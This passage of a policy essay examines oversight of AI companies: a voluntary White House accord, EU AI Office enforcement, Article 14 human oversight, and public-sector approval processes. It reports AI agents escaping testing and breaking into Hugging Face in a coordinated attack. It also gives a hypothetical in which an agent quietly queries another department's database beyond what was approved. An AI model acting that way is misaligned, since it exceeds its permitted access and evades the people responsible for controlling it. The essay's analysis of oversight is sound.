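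The accord is voluntary. Trump calls it "morally binding", and its text, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, leaves open whether lawmakers should eventually turn the measures into law. Trump set up an AI task force a few days later, but according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*, nothing the government had released at that point gave it a role in enforcing the accord. The task force's head, Jay Clayton, has since compared the government to a "cop on the beat". MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that the task force is considering mandatory incident reports. Its recommendations are due by the beginning of February 2027, 120 days after 4 October.

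As of early December, most of the accord still consisted of deadlines. At a White House meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* adds that the companies "will aim" to have the board committees meet by the January date. Anthropic's work with METR is a start on external evaluation, but it stems from a promise the company made on its own in September, before the accord.

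An annual audit, such as the one Illinois SB 315 provides for, puts outside review on a regular schedule, but a whole incident can take place between two audits. OpenAI's agents left their first note on the shared package server on 12 May and had broken into Hugging Face by 13 July. A good auditor might still have asked beforehand who could end a test and how staff would know when to end it. Whether the answers prevented anything would depend on who had to act on the audit.

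### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission can check an AI company without its permission. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the part of the EU's AI Act that covers general-purpose models, which most agents run on. It can demand technical documents, run its own evaluations and order corrections, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models*, adds that the Commission can restrict access to a model and fine its provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.5 billion.

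An executive at the software company Veeam expects the AI Office to issue more corrective orders than large fines in its first year. He argues in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) that an order to stop using a system until its provider can prove compliance may hurt more than a fine.

The AI Office began with formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some requests concerned safety, security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright and training data. If a company's answers are inadequate, the AI Office may evaluate the model itself.

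OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their agents' break-ins before they told the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Office found the documents they volunteered insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. By late November the Commission had asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also summarises an open letter urging the European Council to ensure that the Act is fully enforced and that evaluations, fines and removal of models from the market follow the information requests. In late November, the Commission was using its power to investigate but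 was still collecting information about the summer's incidents.

The AI Office's power to stop the behaviour behind those incidents is legally uncertain. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the EU AI Act covers models that escape during testing. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Andrš argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026) that such models may still fall under the Act. If they don't, the AI Office would have the least authority over unreleased models, which outsiders know least about.

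The AI Office also has to find out what companies are doing. It has recruited 38 more staff and can interview a company's employees during an investigation, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. But the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, according to the open letter, which calls for the EU to be able to verify them. A new whistleblower tool that lets engineers and contractors report violations anonymously may help. It relies on people's ability to refuse and to leak, so it can help only while people still do enough of the work to know what is going on.

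The Commission does not depend on AI companies for money, but it can come under political pressure. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would face serious consequences.

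| Check | Independence | What the checker can see | Power to stop | If the company ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own pause | None | Everything the company records | Complete | Criticism at most |
| METR at Anthropic | Nonprofit, but Anthropic chose it | Most of what Anthropic's risk teams see | None | METR can publish its findings |
| White House accord | Each company hires its own auditor | Depends on each company | Only through the company's board | No legal penalty |
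| European Commission | Independent of the companies, but under political pressure | Documents, staff and models, on demand | Can order corrections and restrict a model | Fines |

### Human oversight under Article 14

The AI Act also has rules about the people who supervise AI systems at work. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include many of those that screen job applicants, assess people's credit or decide on public benefits. As far as is appropriate, the overseer must be able to:

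- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

These abilities closely match two of the five conditions, comprehension and authority to stop. But Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors an overseer must catch. A provider could supply clear instructions and a working stop button to someone who has only 72 seconds per decision. Tests with planted errors would better measure whether the oversight is effective.

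The article would apply to an agent that rejects benefit claims overnight, but probably not to one that repairs an export button, because ordinary software maintenance isn't on the list of high-risk uses. So the article leaves out most of the coding agents whose permission prompts companies are now removing.

It also does not apply yet. The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Most of the rules were originally due to apply in August 2026, so the delay is 16 months. If the length of the tasks that agents can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow sixteenfold in that time. Designers will have longer to prepare, but they may have to design supervision for agents very different from today's.

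### Why occasional approvals suit agents poorly

Government agencies already have separate units or individuals who check projects for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility, and who have considerable authority, including the power to veto projects. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) describe these internal checks in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, based on interviews with six German officials from three federal agencies, two state agencies and one municipal agency.

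Project teams consult these units at particular moments, such as when they start a project, process a new kind of data or add a feature. Supervision mostly ends once a unit approves the project. The interviewees often described the relationship as adversarial, and some had reduced a project's scope before showing it to the compliance units. Madison might have seen value in this friction, since a checker with separate interests is more likely to object, but teams that expect opposition also have a reason to tell the units less.

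Occasional approval works reasonably well for software that does the same thing every day. Suppose a data protection officer approves an agent that reads benefit applications. Three months later, the agent starts looking up claimants in another department's database, which its login can access. Nobody has started a project or added a feature, so nothing prompts the officer to look again. If the agent had to ask her every time it did something new, she would soon have more requests than she could read. Schmitz and colleagues note that communication between the units and project teams is already too burdensome.

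The agent in this example also works across two departments, and neither might consider itself responsible for the lookups. A separate compliance unit might not know enough about benefits to tell whether the lookups are reasonable, and the benefits staff might not understand the agent's logs.

Schmitz and colleagues recommend central coordination, with much of the daily oversight done by the departments that use the agents. They want displays that non-technical staff can understand, and a human fallback where automated monitoring is incomplete. This would make the agents easier to understand but could make oversight less independent, because a department that needs an agent to clear its backlog has a reason to overlook the agent's faults. Staff are also often overworked and see extra oversight duties as a burden. Schmitz and colleagues accept that some central oversight must remain.

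Six interviews can't establish how common these problems are, even in Germany. All six officials came from a course on AI that Schmitz coordinated, and the study didn't test any agents. But the mismatch between occasional approval and continuous action doesn't depend on the sample size, and it applies equally to a company whose security team approves an agent once and never looks at it again.

### AI as a fourth actor

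All these arrangements treat an AI system as something a company makes and is responsible for. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that this misses part of what is happening, and proposes treating some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. The title compares AI to a gorilla that goes unnoticed in the room while policymakers discuss it as if it were a tool.

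Their argument starts from the analogies lawmakers use for AI. Lawmakers who think of it as a product regulate its safety when it enters the market. Those who think of it as a platform, like a social network, give individuals rights to information and redress. Those who think of it as infrastructure want tests before anyone switches it on. Each analogy fits some of the risks, but together they produce a patchwork of rules, none of which deals with the power an AI system exercises once it makes decisions across many areas of life.

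Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues instead map how power moves among the four actors. They distinguish economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical power. Epistemic power concerns what people can know, and narrative power concerns the stories they use to understand events. They intend the map to show where AI has upset an existing balance, so that lawmakers can restore it with checks among all four actors. They assume a liberal democracy with a market economy.

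The objection to treating an agent as a fourth actor is that companies could blame it for what their products do. Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own answers, and California has since banned a similar defence. Clayton likewise tells companies, about agents that hack websites, that "if your product does that, you are responsible". Shifting responsibility to an agent would also leave the people it harms without compensation.

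Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues say that their claim describes how AI systems function and does not make the systems persons. They compare AI systems to states and enterprises, which count as actors without having human qualities. The comparison doesn't entirely remove the worry, because the law that treats a company as an actor also usually protects its shareholders from its debts. Lawmakers could use the four-actor map to decide where checks are needed and still keep liability with the people and companies behind each system. The map could then help with cases like the Hugging Face breach, in which hundreds of agents coordinated an attack that no person had planned. But the people who could have prevented the attack all worked for OpenAI, and a check on the company would have reached them.

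### The case against heavier checks

Checks on companies take time and money, and critics argue that the delays and expense also hurt the public. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues recall the complaint that stricter American drug reviews after 1962 caused a "drug lag", in which patients waited for treatments that already existed. A slow review of AI models could delay useful medical or security research in the same way. Companies that have to comply also warn that high costs will drive development to less restrictive countries.

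How much a delay sets a company back depends on which work stops. If a rival's time horizon doubles every four months, it grows by about 8% in two weeks and 68% in three months. A company that stopped all work would fall behind by that much, but a review before release can hold back one model while the company continues its research. The figures are therefore a stronger argument against long general pauses than against audits or incident reports.

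Another danger is capture, in which checkers come to serve the companies they are supposed to check. Evaluators need access to the companies' systems, auditors want next year's contract, and a regulator may rely on the industry for expertise. Clayton has pointed to finance as a model, where regulators worked with the industry to develop ways of measuring risk. This can produce rules that work in practice, but it can also favor the companies that helped write them. Adding more auditors won't help if each one depends on its client. A public body could instead assign the auditors and pay them from a levy on all large developers.

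The US government's main objection to a slowdown is that rivals abroad would not stop. Trump has argued that a slowdown could give Chinese firms an advantage, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Confirms National Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton As New AI Czar* (2026). Clayton rejects a pause for the same reason and says that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws can deal with AI's harms, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Anthropic dropped its pledge for a similar reason, that rival companies would not stop.

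The objection is strongest when a check binds only one competitor. The AI Act covers foreign companies that offer their models in the EU, so the AI Office also monitors the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The Act gives the EU much less control over models that a company in any country uses only at home. According to Uuk, the EU is seeking a global agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, and hopes that the Democrats' victory in the November congressional elections will make American support more likely.
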